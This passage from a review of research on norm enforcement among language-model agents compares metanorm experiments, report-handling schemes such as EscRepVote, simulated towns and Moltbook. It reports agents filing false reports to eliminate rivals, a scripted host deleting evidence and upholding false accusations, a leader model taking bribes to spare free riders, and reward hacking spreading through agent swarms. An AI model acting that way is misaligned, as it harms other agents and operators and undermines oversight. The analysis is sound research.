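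The agents could have enforced a metanorm, since they could punish anyone for any reason, including staying silent about a cheater. A modest threat would have been enough, because an agent does better to give up 20 points and punish the cheater if it sees more than a 22 percent chance of losing 90 points for its silence.

The prompts gave each agent a level of boldness and of vengefulness, such as "5 out of 7". Horiguchi and colleagues ran groups with high or low levels of each trait, ten times per combination. Agents punished most when both traits were high, and they describe six of those ten runs in some detail:

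| Runs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating |
| 4 and 9 | An honest agent punished a cheater, and another cheater punished the honest agent |
| 5 and 6 | Nobody punished anyone |

Horiguchi and colleagues call the behaviour in runs 1 and 2 a type of metanorm because the agents judged punishment to be disruptive when everyone was cheating, and acted on this judgement without being instructed to. This is second-order punishment, but it reverses Axelrod's metanorm. His agents risk punishment for sparing a violator, whereas these agents risked it for punishing one, so their safest response to cheating was to say nothing.

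Horiguchi and colleagues do not describe any agent punishing another for sparing a cheater. One could argue that cheating had become the norm in those runs, so that punishing a cheater was wrongful enforcement. But a metanorm supporting cheating would require agents to punish anyone who tolerated an honest test-taker, and the paper does not describe that either. The study's conclusion has still spread. Anagnou and Salge, for example, list it among reports that language models enforce metanorms.

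In runs 4 and 9, cheaters retaliated against agents that had punished other cheaters. In their written reasoning, they described this as protecting agents that used the same strategy. An enforcer in this game loses 20 points when it punishes a cheater and another 90 for each of the cheater's allies that retaliates. A metanorm can usually overcome the threat of revenge from a single violator, but if violators defend one another, enforcement becomes more dangerous as violations become more common.

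Two further experiments selected agents by their payoffs. In one, the two highest scorers left two copies each, the middle three left one, and the lowest two left none. The program then gave one randomly chosen agent a new random value for one trait. Over 40 generations, average boldness and vengefulness circled around the middle of the scale, and the number of punishments rose before settling down. Horiguchi and colleagues interpret this as selection for a balance between the two traits, but mutation could explain much of it, because random replacement keeps pulling the averages towards the middle. The program replaced one of 14 trait values in every generation, or about 7 percent, compared with about 3 percent in Axelrod's model.

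The other experiment replaced the numerical traits with personality descriptions of about ten words, which GPT-4 reworded between generations. Cheaters soon disappeared in two of the five trials, while many agents cheated in another. Agents generally punished more where cheating was more common. These outcomes depended partly on the initial personalities. The reported results include how often agents punished, but not whether they punished anyone for leniency.

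### Eight Llama 3 agents with ready-made strategies

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues got language-model agents to punish non-punishers by instructing them to do so. Eight agents run by Llama 3 eat in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the budget meal counts as cooperating, and ordering the premium meal counts as defecting. The prompt assigns each agent one of Boyd and Richerson's four strategies. After the meal, agents decide whether to punish defectors. In a second stage, agents with the moralist strategy punish those who did not punish a defector.

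A formula then decides who changes strategy. It compares an agent's score with that of a randomly chosen other agent, and the probability of adopting the other's strategy is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other agent's lead. The probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if the other agent leads by one point, and 95 percent if it leads by three.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes. The first had three moralists, two cooperator-punishers, one easy-going cooperator and two reluctant cooperators. The second had one moralist fewer and one reluctant cooperator more. They ran each mix once, for ten meals, under each of three punishment settings:

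| Ratio of the target's loss to the punisher's cost | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second meal | Reluctant cooperators dominated |
| 3:1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained | All agents became moralists |
| 6:1 | All agents soon became moralists | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained |

Explicit punishment values made a clear difference, since reluctant cooperators won both runs without them and lost all four runs with them. The effect of a higher ratio is much less clear, because moralists took over completely at 6:1 in the first mix but at 3:1 in the second. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues point out that moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once nobody defects, so agents then switch between the two strategies at random. With eight agents and one run per setting, chance could easily decide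 whether moralists end up alone.

The metanorm can affect the outcome only while somebody is still defecting. Take a group with one agent of each type, and suppose that all of them follow their instructions exactly. The moralist punishes the reluctant cooperator for defecting, the easy-going cooperator for not punishing the defector, and the cooperator-punisher for sparing the easy-going cooperator. Leaving aside the meals themselves, the agents lose the following:

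| Strategy | Cost of punishing | Total loss at 3:1 | Total loss at 6:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Easy-going cooperator | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperator-punisher | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Reluctant cooperator | 0 | 6 | 12 |

At 3:1, the moralist does no better than the second-order free rider it punishes. At 6:1, it does better than everyone else, unless the premium meal is worth at least 9 points more to the defector. But this advantage ends when the reluctant cooperator reforms after its first punishment. The metanorm therefore has very little time to have an effect in the simulations, and none includes a version without it for comparison.

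The language model also made few decisions of its own. Its choice of meal matched the assigned strategy every time, and it punished reliably as instructed. A short conventional program with the same four strategies and the same formula would probably have produced similar results. The simulations do show that Llama 3 could follow a moralist's instructions, including the one to punish agents that spare non-punishers.

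Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that in the runs without explicit values, the model chose punishments too weak to make defecting unprofitable. Both runs ended with reluctant cooperators in the majority, but these agents cooperate permanently once punished, so their share of the population does not equal the rate of defection.

### Prompts, payoffs and training

The behaviour in these experiments has different origins, and only some of it arose without instructions:

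| Study | Written into the prompt | Selected by payoff | Not specified in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The rules of the game | Nothing | Preferring rewards to punishment; free riding by some models |
| Zarov and colleagues | The rules of the game | The model itself, through training on other tasks | Contributing less when there is no punishment |
| Teo | The rules of the game | Nothing | Punishing high contributors |
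| Gupta and colleagues | A selfish or altruistic starting attitude; the option to punish violators | Nothing in the language-model runs | The policies that villagers proposed |
| Horiguchi and colleagues | Levels of boldness and vengefulness, or a short personality | Which traits or personalities persisted, in two experiments | Punishing the punishers; defending fellow cheaters |
| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Complete strategies, including the moralist's | Which strategy each agent followed | Weak punishments when the values were left open |

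The only agents here that clearly punished non-punishers were instructed to do so. In Horiguchi and colleagues' study, some agents punished punishers without being told to, but the prompt still contributed to this behaviour. These agents had high levels of both boldness and vengefulness, and agents prompted to be bold and vengeful are likely to cheat and then retaliate when punished.

Behaviour that is missing from the prompt may also come from training rather than from interaction between the agents. Anagnou and Salge distinguish between stakes that researchers write into a prompt and stakes that a model acquired in training. A model may treat tokens as valuable because people in its training text care about money, or object to punishment because those people do. In that case, people maintained the norm among themselves, and the model only reproduces it. Two of the Qwen models punished high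 contributors in the first round, before the agents had time to develop a norm together, so this behaviour must have come from training or from the wording of the prompt.

Zarov and colleagues' comparison comes close to one of Anagnou and Salge's tests, which checks whether a behaviour disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish one another. High contributions largely disappeared, at least in the later versions of the model. Researchers could run the same test on a metanorm by repeating Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' simulation many times with and without the second punishment stage. To learn whether agents would enforce a metanorm unprompted, they would also have to remove the moralist's instructions and let agents see who had chosen not to punish whom.

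## Reporting and removal systems for agents on shared platforms

On a shared platform, an agent that sees a violation can often report it and leave the punishment to the operator. A report may take only a line of text, so an agent saves little effort by leaving the reporting to others. But false accusations take just as little effort, and an agent that competes for votes or customers gains from a rival's removal whether or not the rival did anything wrong.

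*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses three simulated platforms to compare five ways of handling reports.

### Good and bad agents with a report button

| Platform | What agents do | What they earn | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Advertise a product in short posts | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a paired rival | 1 point if most of five simulated users prefer their answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
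| Fishing | Take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that holds 3,000 | The fish they catch | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents on the first two platforms and 4 to 20 on the lake. Any agent could report any other and give a reason. Once removed, an agent earned nothing further. The remaining agents saw which agents had been removed but not who had reported them, so they could not easily retaliate.

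Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three platforms. They trained the matching good agents on good advice and secure code. They made other bad agents with prompts of three strengths. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, the next hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and the strongest told it to use the report button to eliminate them.

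At first, the platform removed every reported agent without checking. The fine-tuned bad agents soon abused this on the social media and chatbot platforms, where they filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents. One bad agent explained that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents disappeared from these platforms nearly as fast as bad ones.

On the lake, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish rival benefits from reporting it. On the other two platforms, an honest competitor is as much of an obstacle as a dishonest one. The prompted agents filed false reports on the lake too. Even those told only to win aggressively filed so many that most agents were gone within three rounds.

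False reporting increased when Ye and Steinhardt doubled the number of fine-tuning examples from 10,000 to 20,000, but it did not increase with the number of competitors. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same training.

### Five ways to handle a report

- **Naive:** the platform removes every reported agent.
- **Checked:** a small language model reads the target's recent actions, and the platform removes the target only if the model confirms a violation.
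- **Backfire:** the platform also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reliability score based on its past reports, and the platform gives more weight to reports from reliable agents.
- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but a false report counts for more than a valid one, and each further false report adds a larger penalty than the one before.

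The reliability score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + F),

where v is the number of reports the checking model has upheld and F is the total penalty for those it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Whenever an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target. It checks the target once that total reaches 2/3, so a new agent's report triggers a check by itself.

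Suppose an agent has filed three valid and three false reports. Its score depends on how heavily false reports count:

| Weight of false reports | F | Score | Valid reports needed to offset three false ones | False reports it could fit into 300 without falling below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as valid reports (RepVote) | 3 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6 | 100 |
| Three times as much | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 18 | 42 |
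| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 | 5/24 = 0.21 | 36 | 9 |

Two reports from agents with a score of 5/9 or 5/15 would trigger a check, but it would take four from agents with a score of 5/24. The last column shows why Ye and Steinhardt added escalation. With equal weights, an agent can file two valid reports for every false one and keep its influence indefinitely, whereas under escalating weights any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports eventually loses its influence.

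This also applies to honest agents that make occasional mistakes. By the same formula, an agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports falls below its starting score with its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports, and keeps falling from there. The simulations were probably too short for this to matter. On a platform that runs indefinitely, the most diligent reporters could end up with the least influence unless old mistakes expired.

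### How well the five methods worked

Ye and Steinhardt tracked what share of violators and what share of compliant agents each method had removed as a run went on. They combined the two into a score on which 1 means no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. Each figure averages eight runs:

| Platform and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
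|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
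| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and was always clearly better than chance. In eight of them it needed less checking than the Checked method, because reports from unreliable agents rarely triggered a check. It is therefore the best choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

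The smaller differences in the table may be noise. When Ye and Steinhardt increased the severity of EscRepVote's penalty, with four runs per setting, its score against aggressive chatbots went from 4.43 to 3.13, then 6.61, then 3.64. They attribute such peaks to chance.

Backfire had both the worst and some of the best results. It did well against agents ordered to abuse the report button, because they filed many false reports and were removed for it. But it treats one honest mistake like systematic abuse. If an honest agent files one report per round and the checking model wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, the agent has only a 46 percent chance of surviving 15 rounds. On the social media platform where agents were told to win, Backfire had removed about the same share of violators as EscRepVote by the end, but about twice the share of compliant agents.

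The checking model makes such errors more likely. It has only 0.6 billion parameters because Ye and Steinhardt wanted checks that a large platform could afford. It is also given only the target's actions, whereas the larger model used later to determine who had broken the rules was given the agents' reasoning too. An honest reporter can therefore lose its reputation or its place on the platform even when its report is correct.

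### Silence goes unpunished

Backfire, RepVote and EscRepVote penalise wrongful enforcement, but none of the five methods penalises an agent that sees a violation and does not report it. Under the two reputation methods, an agent that never reports keeps its starting score of 2/3.

Backfire gives agents a reason to keep quiet. Suppose 16 equally popular agents share 64 votes a round, so each gets 4. If the platform removes one of them, the other 15 get about 4.27 each, whether or not they reported it. A reporter therefore gains about 0.27 votes a round if the platform upholds its report and loses 4 if the platform rejects it. On average, it gains from reporting only if the risk of rejection is below 1 in 16. With 64 agents, the risk has to be below 1 in 64. Agents that stay silent get the same gain from a successful report without taking the risk, which makes them second-order free riders.

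Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that many violations could go unreported when reporting is voluntary. They suggest small rewards for accurate reports, or compulsory peer review, in which agents occasionally examine a randomly chosen agent as a condition of staying on the platform. They did not test either proposal or a penalty for failing to report, so predictions about such a penalty have to rest on reasoning about the payoffs.

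Suppose an agent sees something that is a violation with probability p. A false report costs it R. Silence about a real violation costs it M, but only if the platform finds out, which happens with probability d. Leaving aside any gain from the rival's removal, the agent does better to report if

p > R / (R + dM).

| Expected penalty for silence (dM) | Report if the chance of a violation is above |
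|---|---|
| None | Never |
| Equal to the penalty for a false report | 50% |
| Three times as large | 25% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

A penalty for silence would thus get agents to report, but a heavy one would also make them report on weak evidence. In the last row, a 10 percent suspicion is just enough to make reporting worthwhile, and nine out of ten such reports would be false. If false reports carried no penalty, agents would do best to report every suspicion, and the platform would have to check far more reports. Under EscRepVote, honest agents would also use up their reputation on doubtful cases and have less influence in clear ones.

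To penalize agents for not reporting a violation, the platform also needs to know which agents saw it and ignored it. It will often learn of a violation only because another agent reported it. If no agent reports, the platform won't discover that any of them stayed silent, so agents that expect others not to report can safely stay silent too. As in Axelrod's metanorms game, the penalty would help sustain existing reporting but would do little to start it.

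Compulsory review avoids part of this problem because the platform's operator knows which agents have reviewed which others. The operator can penalise an agent for skipping a review without penalising it for finding nothing wrong. Agents might then approve everything to save effort, but the operator could catch this by sometimes assigning a case whose answer it already knows.

### Sanctions and revenge in a simulated town

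Reporters in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations stayed anonymous. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town where offenders could retaliate. Ten agents, all run by the same Grok model, worked, talked and voted, and could also punch, intimidate or rob one another, or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the town sanctioned the offender if the report was proven. In one version, reports were proven about as often as the police in New South Wales solve each type of crime. In the other, a signed record of every action determined whether a report was proven.

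Reporting turned out to depend heavily on convenience. When agents had to walk to the police station, they reported 16 percent of crimes in the first version and 4 percent in the second. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third in both. Each version then ran five times for two simulated days:

| | Ordinary proof | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
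| Proven reports | 21 | 36 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Crimes against agents that had reported the offender | 15 | 17 |

One agent, called Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one simulated hour, or one turn, later. Anchor had been told in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. Sanctions therefore did not override this agent's instructions, but the result is weaker evidence about agents that have no orders to cause trouble. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with ordinary proof and 11 with the signed record. However, the prompt for the signed record also told them that proof was certain, so the warning alone may explain the difference.

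The sanctions may also have been too weak to deter even an agent that weighed gains against losses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with ordinary proof, both less than the gain. For the loss to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38 percent of intimidations with the signed record and about 78 percent without it. A duty to report could plausibly have raised reporting to the first level, though probably not the second.

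A duty to report would also have exposed more agents to revenge. In the earlier runs with the police station, offenders committed 28 crimes against reporters after 17 proven reports, and 33 crimes after 11 reports. Anchor attacked others so often that some of these crimes may not have been revenge. Still, reporters in this town faced the same danger as people in laboratory experiments who punish free riders and are punished in return.

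### When the judge cheats or takes payment

The methods described so far assume that whoever decides on reports is honest. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. The host was supposed to block crimes and judge reports. In one condition, it followed the researchers' script for cheating. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence, and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

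Over five runs, the cheating host upheld all 55 of its false reports and none of the 42 complaints about its own agents, which had committed 71 crimes. When each organisation instead checked every action against its own copy of the signed record, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their plans in advance and published every run. But the main result follows almost directly from the design, because the cheating organisation had no say over its own agents' actions. The researchers did not test two organisations cheating together or an attack on the protocol.

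The honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected them to stop complaining when nothing came of it. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. If the host had also penalised silence, agents might have had to join in the host's false accusations to protect themselves, much like the people in Axelrod's example of political denunciation.

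A judge can also make bad decisions without a script. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports on 4,320 five-player public goods games in which one player, the leader, could fine the others throughout the game. In some versions, players could also offer the leader private payments. Leaders run by GPT-5.6 Luna gave smaller fines to free riders who offered money, even when prompted to put the group's earnings first. Groups run by Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely used payments, but their leaders often imposed fines so heavy that they cancelled out the gains from cooperation.

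Baltaji and Varshney then let everyone see past contributions, offers to the leader and fines. When one player was a scripted free rider who always offered the leader a small payment, this disclosure lowered the group's earnings by 4 to 15 percent in five of the six combinations of model and leader's instructions. The change in the sixth was not statistically significant. In the GPT groups, the other members also offered the leader at least nine times as much as before.

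A leader who spares a paying free rider is a non-punisher, and disclosure made this visible to the whole group. Members could not fine the leader; they could only contribute less or start paying too. Disclosure did raise earnings by 9 percent in one case without the scripted free rider, where Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders had instructions to put the group first.

### Cheating and whistleblowing in agent swarms

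Agents working on the same task can also see one another's violations, and may copy rather than report them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 12 networks of 256 agents that each worked on a programming problem for five rounds. Every agent could see six neighbours' previous code. The researchers planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code.

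Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest attempts by teammates fail, and none cheated when they saw no earlier attempts. But the effect depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

According to Baltaji and Varshney's summary of *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026), shared channels let cheating spread through a swarm, but they also let the other agents detect fraud, organise resistance and enforce norms. This suggests that some agents will act against cheats when they can see them. The summary does not mention agents punishing others for staying silent, which a metanorm would require.

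### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Its agents can comment on posts and vote them up or down. Two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about whether the agents enforce any norms.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and a comment as enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Instructions drew a larger share of these warnings than other posts did, which Manik and Wang interpret as a sign of emerging norms. Keyword matching is weak evidence for this, because a post on how to secure a server will attract replies about unsafe settings even if nobody disapproves of it.

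For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. The comments received only 1,084 downvotes. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and 3.2 million upvotes, so about 0.6 percent of votes on them were negative, compared with 10 to 20 percent on Reddit. An automated classifier flagged about 141,000 items from the ten accounts with the most harmful content as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Together, these accounts received 218 downvotes and about 80,000 upvotes.

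Both findings can be true, since an agent can post a warning without ever voting against anything. The larger study is much stronger evidence about sanctions because it counts votes directly. If agents hardly ever penalise a harmful post, they are unlikely to penalise one another for tolerating it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of this to the agents' instructions. Agents on Moltbook download a checklist every half hour and work through it. The platform's general guidance included upvoting helpful posts and correcting wrong ones, but the checklist did not, and agents mostly ignored the guidance. Hard limits worked better. When the platform capped what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4.

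A duty to report would therefore probably have to be in the checklist, and even that might have little effect. After agents got a new version with an instruction to upvote everything they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, though Zerhoudi and colleagues had just four days of data after the change.

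## Ways to sustain enforcement without punishing non-punishers

A metanorm penalizes agents that fail to punish. A group can instead make punishing less of a burden or beneficial to the punisher, or hand the job to an institution. Most of these alternatives bring back the second-order problem in another form, for example as the question of who provides the rewards or supports the institution.

### Withholding help

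Refusing to help a defector punishes the defector and lets the punisher keep what helping would have used up. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) built a two-stage model on this idea in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*. In the first stage, each member of a group of n can give up C to contribute to a benefit that the others share. In each period of the second stage, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give up c to provide that member with b. After each period, the second stage continues with probability w.

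Shunners contribute in the first stage and then help only members in good standing. Anyone who did not contribute stays in bad standing permanently. A contributor that fails to help someone in good standing loses its good standing until it next helps someone.

A shunner keeps its good reputation and saves c when it refuses to help a member in bad standing. A member who helps everyone gives up c and gains nothing in return, so sparing defectors no longer brings an advantage. Mistakes even help shunners, because they temporarily put some members in bad standing and give shunners more chances to save c.

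If e is the chance that a member who means to help fails to do so, defectors cannot invade a population of shunners as long as

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c)(1 − we) > C.

With n = 100, b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.95 and e = 0.05, the left side is about 17.9, so the threat of exclusion can easily enforce a contribution of 5. The condition does not include the group's benefit from the contribution, so shunners, like moralists, can sustain a harmful norm.

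Shunners also have trouble getting started. Suppose everyone else practises mutual aid but ignores who contributed in the first stage. A lone shunner gives up 5 points to contribute, then refuses to help the non-contributors. The others consider one another respectable, so they see these refusals as selfish and stop helping the shunner. With the numbers above, and ignoring mistakes, the shunner ends up 23 points behind the others.

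Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out members who accept help but never give any, and showed that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version when such members appear. In the full model, shunners stop helping such a member after its first refusal. The objection is therefore most serious where refusals go unnoticed, a case Panchanathan and Boyd exclude by assuming that every member knows every other member's history.

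Someone has to collect that information. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, point out that members can avoid contributing to the monitoring and judging of others, which easily destabilises cooperation. Under their remedy, members who do not contribute to the assessment system get a bad image, and others refuse to help them. This is very close to a metanorm, except that members enforce it by withholding help.

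Groups can also disagree about who deserves help. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) modelled people who belong to both a small group and a larger one. Under a range of conditions, wanting a good reputation in the small group undermined cooperation in the larger one. An agent that works for one company and trades on a shared platform could face the same conflict.

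### Rewarding enforcers

In the four-player example, a contributor paid 2 tokens to punish the defector. If the others gave each punisher slightly more than 2 tokens, punishers would come out ahead. But this creates another free-rider problem, because each player would do better by letting the others fund the reward.

People may be more willing to use second-order reward than second-order punishment. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, suggest that second-order reward may thwart free riding where punishment does not. Kiyonari, in *Punishing non-cooperators doesn't yield a solution to the problem of cooperation*, reports that voluntary second-order punishment was very rare but second-order rewarding was common. The students in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' study likewise left non-punishers unpunished.

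In a model by Okada and colleagues, anyone willing to reward cooperators automatically rewards other rewarders too, according to Asian Scientist's *Does Giving Rewards Solve Social Dilemmas?* This assumption stops the regress. Axelrod similarly assumed that anyone willing to punish defectors also punishes non-punishers.

Rewards for cooperation also become more expensive as more agents cooperate. Paying each of 100 cooperators 1 token costs 100 tokens every round, whereas punishing defectors costs almost nothing when hardly anyone defects. Rewarding only the punishers avoids this expense, but it gives them a reason to look for violations or provoke them, as the bounties in Sobkowicz's model did.

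The reward for punishing can sometimes come from the joint project. Wang and colleagues let the return on contributions depend on who is in the group, and found that punishers become more common when groups made up only of punishers get a higher return. This is useful only if enforcement makes the work more productive.

### Copying the majority while groups compete

Henrich and Boyd showed that a slight tendency to copy the majority can keep people punishing once most of them do. Competition between groups can also keep people punishing. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) argued that such competition sustains punishment more easily than it sustains cooperation without punishment, because punishers give up less as defectors become rare.

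In the four-player example, contributing costs a member 12 tokens a round however many of the others defect. Punishing costs 2 tokens per defector, so if each of the other three defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, a punisher loses 0.06 tokens a round on average compared with a second-order free rider. Groups that enforce contributions earn up to 128 tokens in total instead of 80. If poorer groups copy richer ones or disappear, this difference between groups can easily outweigh punishers' small disadvantage within each group.

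However, neither process explains how punishers become common in their first group. Competition between groups weeds out norms that make a group poorer, but it can favour norms that enrich a group at the expense of outsiders, such as price fixing. It also works only if groups stay different from one another, which is harder when agents often move between them.

An operator could imitate this process by running many teams of agents and copying the rules of the most successful ones. If the operator measured success only by each team's own earnings, however, this might select for collusion.

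### Paying into a punishment fund

In pool punishment, members pay in advance for an institution that punishes on their behalf. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared it with peer punishment in a population of 100 players who imitated whoever earned more. Groups of five played a public goods game in which each contribution of 1 was tripled and split among the other four players. Anyone could stay out of the game and earn 1.

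Pool punishers paid a further 0.7 into the fund before the game. The fund then fined each offender 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. What a player earns among four pool punishers depends on whom the fund may fine:

| Player's choice | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines those who do not pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but does not pay into the fund | 2.0 | −0.8 |
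| Does neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the fund fined only defectors, second-order free riders earned the most, and pool punishers made up only one seventh of the population in the long run. When the fund also fined people who did not pay into it, pool punishers took over the whole population.

Peer punishers hardly needed second-order punishment. By Sigmund and colleagues' formula for very rare experimentation, they made up about 94 percent of a population of 100 with or without it. When peer and pool punishers competed directly, pool punishers won if second-order free riders were punished, and peer punishers won otherwise.

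Pool punishment therefore still involves punishing second-order free riders, but it makes them easier to find. When everyone contributes, nobody can tell a peer punisher from a member who would never punish. With a fund, it is always clear who has paid. Members also don't have to decide whom to fine.

This stability comes with lower payoffs. When there is nobody to punish, pool punishers earn 1.3 each, while peer punishers earn 2, because pool punishers still pay a fee to the fund.

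Both kinds of punishment also depended on the option to stay out. When the game was compulsory, only defectors remained. When players could stay out, contributors, defectors and those who stayed out replaced one another in a cycle, as in Rand and Nowak's model, which repeatedly gave punishers a chance to establish themselves. Sigmund and colleagues left out antisocial punishment and did not specify who would set up the fund or prevent its misuse.

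### Voting for an authority

People rarely punish non-punishers themselves, so it is puzzling that they would support an institution that fines people who don't pay for enforcement (second-order free riders). Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, found that this support depends on how people choose. People leaned towards a community that did not punish second-order free riders when they could move freely between two communities, but preferred the one that did when they voted once and the majority's decision bound everyone.

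A likely reason is that a person who moves can escape the fee while others keep paying it, whereas the outcome of a vote applies to everyone. But a vote is binding only if something already forces the losing side to comply.

Language-model agents can also write and vote on their own laws. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds and proposed laws as short computer programs, which a checker tested before the vote. When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of runs with laws lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of runs without laws, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

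When the lake could not feed everyone, laws barely helped. Agents often proposed exiling a member but passed only 1.6 percent of the laws whose preview named the victim. Rehm then gave eight models the same exile law with different timing. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named someone who would leave at once, and 55 percent of the time when the removal was set for later.

Exile in this experiment was a response to scarcity, not a punishment for an offence. Still, the result suggests that agents may agree more readily to a penalty before they know who will bear it, which would favour rules adopted in advance. It also means whoever designs the ballot can influence which penalties pass. Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised survival under severe scarcity from 2.5 to 15 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant either.

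### Mediators and contracts

Two simple arrangements make cooperation worthwhile without requiring any player to punish. In an example game, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0.

- **Mediator:** players may let a neutral program choose for them. It cooperates if both have delegated and defects if only one has. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting directly earns 1. If the other player defects directly, delegating earns 1, the same as defecting.
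- **Contract:** anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A lone defector then ends with 1 and its victim with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared these arrangements with repeated play and reputation. Six language-model set-ups, all told to maximise their own points, played four games against one another in every combination. For the mediator and the contract, the players proposed designs and voted on them before playing. On the scale below, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

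| Arrangement | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

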